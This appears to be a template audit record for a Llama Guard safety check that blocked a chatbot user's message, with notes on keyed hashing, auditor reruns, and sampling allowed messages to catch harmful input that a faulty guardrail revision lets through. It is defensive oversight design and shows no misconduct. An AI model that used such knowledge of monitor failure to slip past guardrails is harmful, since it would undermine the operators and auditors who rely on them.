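| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Number <ID>, received 5 December 2026, 14:03:22 UTC |
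| Message | Keyed hash <value>; encrypted text kept until 5 June 2027 |
| Point of check | User's message, before the chatbot received it |
| Server | guard-07, started 1 December 2026, 06:10 UTC |
| Guardrail | SHA-256 of lock record: <64 characters> |
| Safety model | meta-llama/Llama-Guard-4-12B, commit <40 characters> |
| File check | All hashes matched when the server started |
| Full input to the model | SHA-256 of the message inside its template: <64 characters> |
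| Settings | bfloat16; batch of 8; no random sampling; message not shortened |
| Raw output | "unsafe", "S9" |
| Decision rule | Block if the first line is "unsafe"; SHA-256 of rules file: <64 characters> |
| Fallback or override | None |
| Action | Message dropped; chatbot not called; user saw refusal text 3 |
| Attestation | None |
| Last test of this version | 28 November 2026; results at <location> |
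| Protection of the log | Hash of previous entry <value>; daily hash sent to outside auditor |

The keyed hash uses a secret number as well as the message. With an ordinary hash, anyone who obtained the log could guess short messages, hash them and look for a match. The encrypted text lets an authorised auditor rerun the message through the archived files. If the archived model returns "safe" with the same settings, the auditor should first look for rounding noise and then ask whether the server ran the recorded version.

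The operator should keep the same record for a random sample of messages that the guardrail allowed. A log of blocked requests can show false alarms, but it won't include the harmful messages that a bad revision lets through.
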